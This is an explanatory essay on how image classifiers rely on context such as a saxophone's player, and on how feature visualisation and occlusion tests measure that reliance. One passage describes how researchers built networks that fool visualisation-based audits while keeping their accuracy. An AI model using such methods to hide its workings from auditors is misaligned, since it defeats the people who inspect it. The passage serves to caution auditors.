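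Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that more data can help at first and then do harm. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total includes the bits needed to state a rule, which increase with its complexity, and further bits for every image the rule predicts poorly. In an invented example, a rule based on the player takes 1,000 bits plus 0.5 bits per image, while a rule based on the instrument takes 5,000 bits plus 0.1 bits per image. The player rule needs fewer bits up to 10,000 images, and the instrument rule needs fewer after that.

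But with still more data, training can favour a third kind of rule, which combines the object with complicated details of the surroundings. These details improve predictions on the training data but may fail elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that also carried a colour and a watermark. The colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and the watermark was reliable but took a lot of data to learn. In separate experiments, networks switched from colour to digit shape and from digit shape to watermark. The switch points closely matched the theory's predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the theory assumes that each rule uses separate features, whereas a real classifier can combine some features of the player with some of the saxophone.

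### Is using the player a mistake?

One view is that a classifier that uses the player is making a correct inference. In the worked example, ignoring the player would raise errors from 379 to 595. *Spawrious* (2023) likewise argues that spurious features aren't always harmful. Marty and colleagues describe even memorising the training examples as the rational solution when there are too few of them to justify a more complex rule. On this view, the inference fails only when someone uses the classifier on a new collection. If only 10% of saxophones there have players and everything else stays the same, a photograph without a player in which the detector fires has a 67% probability of showing a saxophone, not the 31% learned from the training collection.

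The training data may not settle what people meant by "saxophone", which complicates the opposing view that the classifier has failed to learn it. If every saxophone in the collection had a player and nothing else did, "saxophone" and "player" would fit the labels equally well. Bell and Wang make a similar point about the tench, a fish that often appears in ImageNet in the hands of the person who caught it. ImageNet has a label for the fish but none for an angler, which is part of why the angler counts as irrelevant. In a later version of their study, they extended their reading to 287 papers. The most common objection to a correlation, in 44% of them, was that it wouldn't generalise to new data. No classifier can work on every possible collection, but researchers rarely specified which new data they had in mind.

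*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, but Hermann and colleagues offer a useful measure. They compare a network's reliance on a feature with that of the statistically best classifier for the same data, and count only the excess as bias. By this standard, giving the player a weight of ln 4 in the worked example is not a mistake. It was a mistake for networks to rely too heavily on bird backgrounds, and for Shah and colleagues' networks to reach only 95% accuracy when perfect features were available. Those networks failed on the training distribution itself, so their errors can't be defended as correct inference.

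Under correct inference, context also matters less when the object is easy to recognise. *Contextual Reliability* (2023) argues that the best robust classifier relies on different features in different situations. A player is a useful clue on a dark stage but should make almost no difference when the instrument is in plain view. Suppose a better shape detector still fires on 90% of saxophones but on only 0.001% of other images. When it fires, the probability of "saxophone" is 99.97% with a player and 99.6% without one. If a classifier recognises a clearly visible saxophone with a player but misses the same instrument alone, it either hasn't learned the shape well enough or gives the player too much weight.

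## How does feature visualisation bring out the player, and how far can the picture be trusted?

In the worked example, the player's influence was a single number, ln 4, but a real network has no such number to look up. InceptionV3 has just over 27 million adjustable weights, according to *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, Badger's online account of making class pictures, and none of them is labelled "player". Researchers therefore search for an image that gets a very high saxophone score and look at what it contains. They call this search activation maximisation.

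### From noise to a saxophone

The search usually starts from random noise. A program feeds the noise to the trained network and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. The gradient gives the rate at which the score would change as each colour value in the image increased. An image 299 pixels square has 268,203 colour values, and one backward pass through the network covers them all. The program moves each value slightly in the direction that raises the score, adjusts the image to keep it close to natural photographs, and repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, whereas training uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights instead of the images.

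Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the goal as a score minus a penalty. With the class score $f_k(x)$ from before, it is

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, f_k(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. A program can also constrain the image directly, for example by blurring it after every step. Both kinds of constraint are image priors.

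The program could maximise the probability of "saxophone" instead of its score. But Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out in *Feature Visualization* that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other labels unlikely. The photograph in the first example scored 7 for "saxophone", 5 for "trombone" and 4 for "plunger", so the probability of "saxophone" was 84%. Lowering the trombone score to 3 raises that probability to 94% without changing the saxophone score. Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures by maximising the score, but they were less sure why, since the probability may simply be harder to maximise.

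Whether the search maximises the score or the probability can affect how much of the player appears in the picture. In that example, the man added as much to "trombone" as to "saxophone". If a change to the image makes him more prominent and adds one more point to both, the saxophone score rises to 8 but the probability only reaches 87%. If a clearer view of the instrument's bell adds one point to "saxophone" alone, the score also rises to 8, but the probability reaches 94%. A search that maximises the score treats the two changes as equally good. A class picture can therefore include a player who does little to help the network distinguish between instruments. In principle, it could even include something that raises all 1,000 scores equally and never affects a label.

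### How a player gets into the picture

The class score is a weighted sum of unit activations, so its gradient is a weighted sum too:

$$\nabla_x f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\nabla_x \phi_j(x)$$

Each unit with a positive weight pushes the image towards the patterns it responds to, and a larger weight pushes harder. If a unit that responds to the saxophone's bell and a unit that responds to people both have positive weights, each step makes the image look slightly more like a bell and a person. Units with negative weights push their patterns out of the image. The player appears because training gave the person unit a positive weight for "saxophone", even though no part of the program refers to people.

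The player may appear several times or in pieces, because GoogLeNet and many later networks compute a unit's final activation by averaging its responses over a grid of positions. Two heads in different corners therefore count for about twice as much as one, even if neither has a body. Photographs seldom show a saxophonist's fingers in several places at once, so training gave the network little reason to score such images low. At a larger image size, Badger's picture for "collie" contained the dog's face at widely different scales. Typical features also come out exaggerated, as in Badger's picture for "stove", which has much larger flames than a real stove.

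Badger used GoogLeNet to make pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the one for "barbell" includes an arm. This closely resembles the 2015 dumbbell result of Mordvintsev and colleagues, and it is a useful replication because that team did not publish its code and Badger wrote separate code. But barbells and dumbbells are similar objects that people photograph in the same gyms, so the two results are weak evidence of how common such context is in other classes. Badger also judged the pictures by eye and did not count arms in the training photographs.

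The picture for "neck brace" includes faces, as one would expect from photographs of people wearing neck braces, but they look like animals' faces. Badger attributes this to ImageNet having no classes that distinguish human faces, and to GoogLeNet having seen far more faces of dogs and other animals. The lack of such classes is probably the better reason, because the count by Yang and colleagues shows that human faces aren't rare in ImageNet. A network has to learn the details of dogs' faces to tell breeds apart, but hardly any label depends on the details of a human face. It may therefore respond to a person wearing a neck brace or playing a saxophone with units it developed mainly for animals, so a dog-like blob behind a saxophone could still represent the player.

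### Where does the legibility come from?

Without a prior, the search usually produces noise. Badger's first attempt at a daisy scored highly with the classifier but looked nothing like a daisy. Olah and colleagues say such images are full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. They trace the patterns partly to layers that skip over positions or merge them, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. If the search runs long enough, some of what the unit really detects tends to appear as well, but the noise dominates.

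The simplest priors suppress these patterns without using any information about particular objects. The two researchers who made the fence and sunglass pictures published their settings, which combine several such priors. Their program enlarged the image in three stages, each 1.5 times the size of the last, until it measured 672 pixels a side. Starting small lets the overall layout form before the details. Each stage took 2,000 steps, and every 20 steps a filter evened out differences between neighbouring pixels. The program also shifted the image at random by 32 pixels at each stage. This shifting, called jitter, works because a pattern that depends on one exact position loses its effect when it moves.

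These priors have drawbacks. Blurring removes the edges of a saxophone along with the noise, so Tyka used bilateral filters, which smooth an image but preserve its edges. In one version, Badger blurred the image only for the first three quarters of the steps, so that a general shape could form before the details.

The two researchers argued that the more legible a class picture is, the less it shows of how the network itself represents images, because people can read it only after someone has added constraints that suit human eyes. They proposed treating the pictures as illustrations rather than direct traces of the network's representations. Measurements by Fel and colleagues partly support this argument. As they removed constraints one by one from their own method, the average class score in the FlexiViT network rose from 5.12 to 11.7, while the pictures became less like real photographs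 of the class.

But a constraint that makes a picture legible need not supply its content. Blur and jitter affect whether an arm looks like an arm or like static, but they contain no information that would put an arm in the "barbell" picture and flames in the "stove" picture. If both classes are visualised with the same priors, that difference has to come mainly from the network. The argument against trusting legible pictures therefore applies more to how the player looks than to whether one appears.

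Fel and colleagues tried to keep this advantage while making pictures for newer networks, on which the older priors had failed. Their method, MACO, relies on the fact that any image is a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Fel and colleagues found that the older method of Olah and colleagues put far more energy into fine waves than natural photographs do when they applied it to a vision transformer. They therefore fixed the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and let the search change only the phases:

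$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

In this formula, $r$ holds the fixed magnitudes, $\varphi$ holds the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The magnitudes are fixed because psychological experiments found that people recognised objects mainly by phase. During the search, MACO also adds random noise and takes random crops that cover a quarter of the image on average. Serre Lab's *LENS Project* shows pictures made this way.

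The average magnitudes come from a collection with many musicians in it, but they don't record where anything is, so they are unlikely to make a musician appear in the picture. They could, however, prevent one from appearing. Fel and colleagues warn that a picture may have to depart from the wave pattern of natural images to reveal a spurious feature.

### When the prior has already seen saxophonists

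Other priors carry information about objects. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used an image generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search changes these numbers instead of changing the pixels directly. Since the generator can only produce images similar to those it learned from, the fine noise disappears. Olah and colleagues say that learned priors of this kind give the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear which parts come from the classifier.

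Using a trained image generator for feature visualisation is a serious problem for the saxophone, because the player may come from the generator rather than the classifier. If most saxophones in the generator's training photographs came with players, it might draw a convincing saxophone only in someone's hands. The picture would then show a saxophonist even if the classifier responded only to the instrument. One could check by using the same generator with a classifier trained only on photographs of saxophones without players. If the player still appeared, it probably came from the generator.

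*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) avoids a generator but uses real photographs more directly. The method takes 50 random training images of the class and records how strongly they activate the units in several layers. For each type of unit, it sorts the activations across the image from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists over the 50 images. It then changes a noise image until its sorted lists match these averages, rather than maximising the class score. This discourages repeated fragments, because six copies of a saxophone's bell would produce too many high activations. Sorting discards position, however, so the resulting image can fit parts together wrongly. The supplement to *VITAL* reports trouble with complex scenes such as the ambulance, and a saxophonist on a crowded stage might be just as hard.

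Görgün and colleagues made pictures of ImageNet classes from a ResNet50 network and had two networks label them. The other network was CLIP, which learned to match images with text:

| Source of the pictures | ResNet50 gives the intended label | CLIP gives the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Olah and colleagues | 21.30% | 6.73% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% |
| DeepInversion, which also matches feature statistics | 100.00% | 29.90% |
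| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| Real photographs that ResNet50 labels correctly | not reported | 69.11% |

ResNet50 mislabels most of the pictures that a program made to raise ResNet50's own class scores, because raising the score for one class doesn't stop other classes from scoring higher. It labelled MACO's picture of a Maltese dog "silky terrier", with "coral reef" in second place. In the tests by Fel and colleagues, however, six other classifiers gave the intended label to between 82% and 97% of MACO's pictures from a related network, compared with 20% to 64% for the method of Olah and colleagues. The comparison also depends on image sizes and search settings, which differed between the two papers, and each team's own method did well in its own tests.

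VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise, but they are weaker evidence that a classifier uses the player. If most of the 50 photographs show players, the activations they produce will reflect the players, and the search adjusts the picture to reproduce those activations. In the standard version for classes, the calculation never uses the weights that connect those activations to the "saxophone" score. A unit that responds to people could therefore have a weight of zero for "saxophone" and still contribute to a player in the picture. The picture shows that the network has units that respond to people, but the network may use those units for other labels, such as items of clothing.

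Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that matching activations can encourage background features. For inner units, they therefore multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces this estimate by tracing the target's activation back through the network. When they applied the same correction to the class "agaric", a mushroom, the picture concentrated on the cap and its colour. The uncorrected picture was easier for people to interpret but less faithful to what the classifier used, a trade-off they accept. A corrected picture is more useful for judging whether the classifier uses the saxophone's player.

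The supplement also shows that the pictures depend closely on the reference images. When Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and then 20 images from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the pictures fell from 66.62% to 61.03%, 56.20% and 47.30%, but ResNet50 still gave the intended label at least 99.8% of the time. Very high accuracy on the network being visualised therefore doesn't guarantee that everything in a picture comes from the class.

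### When the classifier uses the player but the picture doesn't show one

A single picture may also leave out context that affects the score. Badger ran the search for "lion" from 16 different noise images. About half produced a recognisable face and mane, and others produced a paw. Pictures for "tractor" showed the tread of a tyre, the side of a wheel or a smokestack, depending on the starting noise. Someone who made only one picture might conclude that the network didn't use manes or smokestacks.

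This happens partly because the search follows whatever the initial noise activates. Units in these networks typically output zero when their input is negative, and a unit at zero passes back no gradient. If the noise contains nothing even slightly person-like, the units that respond to people may never influence the image. Space in the image is also limited. If a patch of saxophone keys raises the score more than a face of the same size, the search may fill the whole image with keys. A photograph usually contains only one saxophone, so a face beside it could still raise the score.

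Researchers have tried several ways to show more than one version of a class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started a separate search from each of several varied photographs in the dataset, so that a class such as "saxophone" might give one picture of an instrument on a stand and another of a concert. Olah and colleagues say this had limited success. Wei and colleagues grouped the training images by their activations and made a picture for each group. Olah and colleagues preferred to make several pictures at once, using a search that favours differences between them. In one case, a single picture suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The varied pictures suggested that it mainly detected fur texture, and dataset examples confirmed this, including a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, favouring differences can also introduce unrelated objects, such as eyes, so a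 player who appears in only one of the varied pictures would need further checking.

The picture can show a clear player even if players were uncommon in the training photographs of saxophones, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. The supplement to *VITAL* identifies one unit in ResNet50 that responds to burritos and dogs' bodies, and another that responds to mattresses and racing cars. If a unit responded to both brass tubes and human arms, training might give it a positive weight for "saxophone" because of the tubes, and the search might produce a picture of the arms. An arm in a photograph would then raise the saxophone score through that unit, even if few of the training photographs of saxophones included arms.

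### Do the pictures help people predict what a network responds to?

Most tests with people have measured something simpler than the role of context. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well pictures matched a class name, rate how well pictures of inner units matched real images, and describe pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. A program scored the descriptions by their similarity to the true class names, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 above those of the other methods. A separate multiple-choice test with 42 people covered only four classes. On these, VITAL and DeepInversion both scored 100%, compared with 92.86% for MACO and 90.48% for the method of Olah and colleagues.

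These results show that people can recognise what VITAL's pictures depict, but not that the classifier uses everything in them. A clear picture of a jazz musician would help people guess "saxophone" whether or not the musician affected the classifier's score.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a harder task in 2021, which Fel and colleagues later adapted. Participants see two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and choose the copy that activates a unit more strongly. Some participants first see class pictures for that unit, and others see none. If the pictures reveal what the unit responds to, people who have seen them should choose correctly more often.

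Fel and colleagues analysed answers from 174 people about 19 classes in three networks. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high with MACO's pictures as with no pictures, and about twice as high with a version of MACO that faded out areas the search had hardly changed. Pictures made with Olah and colleagues' older method gave no significant improvement over no pictures. That is a poor result for the method behind many of the field's best-known images, although the test included newer and deeper networks than the method was made for.

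A design change limits what the study can show about context. In a pilot with 42 people, one square covered the part of the image most important to the unit, and the other was placed where it kept the activation highest. The second square often landed on the background, and even people without any pictures were right 83% of the time. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved that square to another object or another part of the same object. This made the task hard enough to be informative, but it also removed many of the comparisons between an object and its background. The study also had no musical instruments among its 19 classes.

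People may understand a network better from real photographs than from synthetic pictures, as they did in an experiment by Borowski and colleagues (2020) that Fel and colleagues cite. But real photographs are a risky guide to context. If most saxophone photographs contain players, the highest-scoring ones probably will too, even for a classifier that doesn't respond to players. Olah and colleagues defend synthetic pictures on the grounds that the search separates the things that cause a response from things that merely appear alongside them. This defence works best for priors such as blur and jitter, and poorly for a generator trained on photographs or for VITAL's uncorrected class pictures, which can reintroduce the incidental context.

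### Could a different classifier produce the same picture?

A class picture shows an extreme. It tells us where the score is very high but not how the score changes on the way there. Take two invented classifiers that measure how much of an instrument, $i$, and how much of a player, $p$, an image contains, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$f_A = 0.9\,i + 0.1\,p \qquad\qquad f_B = 0.1\,i + 0.9\,p$$

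Suppose two classifiers both give their highest saxophone score, 1, to an image with a complete saxophone and a complete player, and their lowest, 0, to an image with neither. A perfect search for the highest-scoring image would produce the same picture for both. Yet a saxophone alone scores 0.9 with the first classifier and 0.1 with the second. The picture shows that the player raises the score, but not by how much.

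Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Don't trust your eyes*. Suppose someone knows which images activate a unit most and least, knows both activation values, and wants to predict the unit's activation for other images. Without further knowledge, the guess with the best guarantee is always the midpoint of the two values, which can be wrong by up to half the range. Knowing that the unit belongs to a neural network, or even to one trained in the usual way, doesn't improve this guarantee. It also isn't always possible to tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest value.

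The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that some other network with the same picture would behave very differently, but it doesn't show that GoogLeNet is such a network. Researchers also rarely rely on one picture. Still, the theorem means that a class picture isn't proof of how a classifier labels ordinary photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues then built networks designed to produce misleading visualisations. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from synthetic pictures with 99.49% accuracy, and wired its output to a new unit. The new unit copied one existing unit, such as the one for "feather", when the input was a photograph, and another, such as one for doughnuts, when it was synthetic. The search therefore drew a doughnut for a unit that responded to feathers in normal photographs. By repeating this circuit throughout the last layer, they could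 give every class the picture of a different class, or make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

A second trick needed no such classifier. It relied on synthetic pictures usually activating units much more strongly than photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues added filters to a ResNet-50 network that were inactive for natural images and switched on only at these higher activations. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change.

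Probably nobody tampered with the networks behind the dumbbell and barbell pictures, and Geirhos and colleagues say such tampering may rarely be plausible. The tricks matter more to an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide. They also show that a network can process photographs and synthetic pictures by different routes, which raises the question of whether ordinary networks do so too.

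Geirhos and colleagues fed photographs and class pictures to an unaltered InceptionV1 and compared the activations layer by layer. Through the first two thirds of the layers, a class picture was about as similar to photographs of its own class as to photographs of unrelated ones. Its similarity to photographs of its own class rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

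Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these pictures do not explain how networks process natural images. That seems right for the early and middle layers, but it is less decisive for the player. The units that feed directly into the class score are at the end of the network, where the pictures and natural images produce more similar activations. A picture with unnatural colours and textures could still activate the same person-like unit as a photograph of a musician. Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activations in late layers don't prove that the network reached them by the same route. They also tested only the method of Olah and colleagues in this way, so MACO and VITAL might do better or worse.

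They advise using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and combining it with other methods, including dataset examples. A player in the visualisation of the saxophone class is a good reason to cover the players in real photographs of saxophones and measure how far the saxophone score falls.

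## How much does context weigh in a classifier's decisions?

A full test of how much the player affects a classifier's saxophone score uses four versions of one photograph: the original, one with the player covered, one with the saxophone covered, and one with both covered. Covering only the player shows how far the score falls, but that drop is hard to interpret without a comparison, since covering the saxophone instead might lower the score much more, or hardly at all.

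### Four versions of one photograph

The four versions distinguish the two invented classifiers that had the same class picture, $f_A = 0.9\,i + 0.1\,p$ and $f_B = 0.1\,i + 0.9\,p$. The table adds a third, $f_C = i\,p$, whose highest-scoring image is also a complete saxophone with a complete player.

| Version of the photograph | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxophone and player | 1 | 1 | 1 |
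| Player removed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Saxophone removed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the player shows how much a classifier depends on him when the saxophone is in view. Removing the saxophone shows how much of the score remains without it. The version with neither is the baseline, which is needed because a real photograph may still contain a stage and a music stand. Without it, a researcher would attribute any score from those objects to the player.

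Write $s_{11}$ for the score with both, $s_{10}$ for the saxophone alone, $s_{01}$ for the player alone and $s_{00}$ for neither. The player adds $s_{11}-s_{10}$ when the saxophone is there and $s_{01}-s_{00}$ when it isn't. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects the interaction:

$$(s_{11}-s_{10})-(s_{01}-s_{00})$$

It is 0 for A and B, and 1 for C. Removing only the player would make B and C look almost identical, with drops of 0.9 and 1. Removing only the instrument shows the difference, because the musician alone scores 0.9 with B and 0 with C.

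The answer also depends on whether one measures probabilities or log-odds. Take the worked example in which a player multiplied the odds by four and the absence of one divided them by four, and suppose that removing the saxophone switches off the shape detector. The probability is then 88% with both saxophone and player, 31% with only the saxophone, 0.4% with only the player and 0.03% with neither. Removing the player lowers the probability by 57 percentage points when the saxophone is in the picture and by less than half a point when it isn't, so the two appear to interact strongly. In log-odds, removing the player lowers the score by 2.77 in both cases, so there is no interaction. Log-odds are more useful for seeing how a classifier combines its evidence, and probabilities for seeing what a user would notice.

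Raw scores can mislead too, because context may raise the scores of rival classes. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore also records the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x)$$

In the earlier example, a photograph scored 7 for "saxophone", 5 for "trombone" and 4 for "plunger", and the man contributed 2 points to each instrument's score. Removing him lowers the saxophone score by 2 but the margin by only 1, because "plunger" replaces "trombone" as the second-highest label. The classifier still chooses "saxophone", so counting only changed labels would miss his effect.

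### When the edit itself does the damage

Blacking out the player in a saxophone photograph creates an image unlike anything in ImageNet, so if the saxophone score falls, the blacked-out region may be the reason rather than the missing player. For this reason, Singla and Feizi added random noise to regions in *Salient ImageNet* instead of blacking them out. The noise was weak enough that people could still recognise what was underneath.

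Another drawback of blacking out the saxophone is that the hole keeps the instrument's shape. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of removing an object. One of the networks tested picked the right one of nine groups of classes for 55.8% of the images when a black silhouette replaced the object, but for 34.0% when a black rectangle did. The silhouette also leaves more of the surroundings visible, so the outline may not account for the whole difference.

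An image generator could fill the hole more naturally, but Xiao and colleagues avoided using one because they feared it might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Similarly, a generator might fill the space between a musician's hands with a saxophone.

Another option is to try several fills. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and noise backgrounds. The noise has roughly the same mix of coarse and fine waves as natural images, but their phases are random, so it contains no recognisable objects. If a saxophone gets about the same score on all three, the choice of fill probably isn't responsible for that score, although all three are unusual settings for a saxophone.

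The usual reply to the objection is to make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the image. Sharma blurs the patch of interest in one copy of a photograph and a randomly chosen patch in another, then repeats the comparison with larger areas. If covering the player lowers the saxophone score by 3 points and covering an equal area of curtain lowers it by 1, the player accounts for about 2 of the 3 points.

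Covering an equal area of background as a control works less well for a saxophonist than for a small object. If he fills half the picture, there may not be enough curtain behind him to cover. The control area may also contain a music stand that raises the saxophone score, and subtracting its effect would then make the player look less important than he is.

### Swapped backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues tested how much an object's whole background affects classification. They sorted 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad groups, such as dogs, vehicles and instruments, with 450 test images per group. They cut out each object with a program called GrabCut and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In one set of images, the new background came from the same group as the object, and in the other it came from a randomly chosen group. Both sets have rough edges and other traces of editing,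 so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, should mostly reflect the backgrounds.

The results for two copies of the same network, ResNet-50, show why this control was necessary:

| Images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine groups only |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background from the same group | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Background from a random group | 76.3% | 75.6% |
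| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The first network loses 19.9 points when random backgrounds replace the original ones, and 13.9 points when the new backgrounds come from the right group. Using the second result as a control leaves 6 points for the effect of the background, less than a third of the full loss. Some of the 13.9 points may still be due to context, because a background from a photograph of a piano doesn't match a saxophone as well as its own concert stage. The real effect of the background on this network is therefore probably between 6 and 20 points.

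Across several network designs, the gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on only the nine groups. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. They suspected that learning to tell similar classes apart makes a network concentrate on the object, but training with 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Adding more images of the same classes didn't noticeably reduce it.

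The experiment also shows that backgrounds contain more information than an ordinary classifier uses. Networks trained only on images with the objects removed picked the right group 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. ImageNet-trained networks were right about such images only 12% to 21% of the time.

One of the paper's best-known figures is that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. These are images that the network got right in their original form but wrong when the object appeared on a random background. Cutting and pasting may account for some of the 35%, because the same network's accuracy fell by 12 percentage points even when the new background came from the object's own group.

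The other figure, 87.5%, is the share of objects that had at least one background that made the network choose the background's group. This is a worst case, because the researchers could try many backgrounds on each object. The most misleading insect background fooled a network on 52% of the objects that weren't insects. However, only about 3% of the unedited photographs had a background that misled the network about an object it otherwise recognised. Photographs usually show objects in their typical surroundings, so the background helps far more often than it hurts.

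The background gap covers all nine groups together, so it doesn't show how much context matters for musical instruments alone. Even a separate figure for instruments wouldn't show whether backgrounds make a network mistake a saxophone for a trombone, because both are in the same group and the answer would still count as correct. The test measures how context separates instruments from other groups, such as dogs and vehicles. The networks tested date from 2020 or earlier. Among them, accuracy on backgrounds alone tended to rise with overall accuracy, but accuracy on mismatched backgrounds rose faster.

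### Adding noise to the object or to its surroundings

Singla and Feizi looked at particular image regions, because swapping the whole background can't show whether a saxophone score depends on the player or on the stage. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a network trained on images altered to fool it. The units of such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five units with the highest average contribution to the class score, where a unit's contribution is its activation times its weight.

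Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw the five photographs that activated each unit most, with heatmaps showing where the unit responded. They decided whether the unit was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers voted on each unit. They judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, and those 160 came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious.

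The wording of the question affected which features workers marked as spurious. In an early version, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the label. Workers then marked the limbs of dogs as spurious, since a dog without visible legs is still a dog. In the final version, Singla and Feizi asked whether the feature was part of the object.

For each unit, the researchers took the 65 training photographs of the class that activated it most and added noise where the heatmap was bright. In pictures of drakes, noise on either of two spurious regions, which included water, cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 41 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird cut it by at most 4.6. The class "band aid" is closer to the saxophone, because its spurious features include part of a person, the fingers. Noise on the region of one spurious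 unit cut accuracy by 41.5 points, and on that of another by 43.1.

In 34 of the 93 classes, at least one spurious region mattered over 20 points more than at least one core region. On average across classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. A network can be accurate on ordinary images and still depend on spurious regions. One network labelled every triumphal arch and every ostrich correctly, but with very strong noise on the spurious regions it recognised about 40% of the arches and almost none of the ostriches.

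Singla and Feizi recognised a flaw in these comparisons. The heatmaps for spurious units were often larger or brighter, so those regions received more noise in total. To correct for this, they increased the noise on the core regions until the totals were about equal, and reported similar trends.

That is true for eight of the twelve animal classes among the paper's detailed examples, including the drake. In the other four, equalizing the noise reversed the order. For the house finch, noise on the core region had cut accuracy by only 3.1 points, compared with 24.6 for the spurious region. With equal noise, the core-region drop rose to 60 points. Without this control, researchers would have concluded that the network barely relied on the bird itself.

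None of the 59 spurious features that Singla and Feizi illustrate belongs to a musical instrument class. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* later extended the collection to all 1,000 classes, including the saxophone. The collection's website, *Instance-wise soft segmentation masks for core and spurious features of all classes*, lists 5,000 features, an average of five per class.

Heatmaps are also a rough way to separate an object from its surroundings. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) picked 15 classes with very strong spurious cues and collected outlines of the objects. The project page, *Hard ImageNet Dataset*, describes three kinds of measurement: removing the object, adding noise, and checking how much a heatmap of the network's evidence overlaps with the object's outline. All three indicated much more reliance on spurious features than in RIVAL10, a collection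 modelled on the simpler CIFAR10 benchmark. The first two are experiments, but the third is an observation, since a heatmap can highlight the player without showing how the network's decision would change if the player were removed.

The objects in these 15 classes tend to be smaller and further from the centre than those in RIVAL10. *Corner Cases* (2025) finds that in ImageNet more generally, spurious background cues also tend to be stronger when the object is small or off-centre. This fits the experiments in which Hermann and colleagues changed the size of shapes and birds. It is also plausible for a saxophone that takes up a tenth of a concert photograph. But small objects leave more room for context, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether a network relies on context because the object is hard to see or because there is more context in the image.

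### Photographs with the context but not the object

Neuhaus and colleagues argued that tests with noise leave it unclear whether a spurious feature is enough by itself to produce the label, so they searched the web for ordinary, unedited photographs that contained the context but not the object, such as a bird feeder without a hummingbird. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled such photographs "hummingbird". The researchers had discovered the feeder by studying a different, adversarially trained network, which suggests that the error comes from the training photographs.

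A feeder is clearly visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one appears in another 15%. As with the people behind fences, a minority of the photographs was enough for the classifiers to associate feeders with hummingbirds. Some of the web photographs showed bees on a feeder, and the classifiers labeled these "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

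Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two ways context can mislead a classifier. In a class extension, the classifier applies a label to images that contain only the context, such as an empty feeder. In the other, two classes share a feature that appears more often in one of them. For example, jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, and a classifier that links them to fireboats may call a fountain a fireboat. Similarly, if players appeared more often with saxophones than with trombones, a classifier might label a trombonist "saxophone".

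In the two-by-two test, these photographs supply the version without the object. There is no matching photograph of the same garden without a feeder, but the baseline is close to zero anyway, because a random garden rarely gets one particular label out of 1,000. A bigger limitation is that the researchers searched for photographs in which the spurious feature was strong. The results therefore show that a feeder can be enough to produce the label, but not how often an ordinary feeder is.

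The test also can't detect context that matters only when the object is present, such as the player in the worked example. No search would have found a musician without a saxophone whom the classifier labeled "saxophone", yet removing the player from a photograph of a saxophone sharply lowered the probability of that label.

### Splitting a class score into parts

To find the bird feeder, Neuhaus and colleagues divided the class score into parts that people could inspect. They started from each unit's contribution to the score and looked at how these contributions varied across the training photographs of one class. Units that respond to different parts of a feeder will tend to rise and fall together. A standard technique called principal component analysis finds such joint patterns, or components. The score is then exactly equal to a constant plus the contributions of the components:

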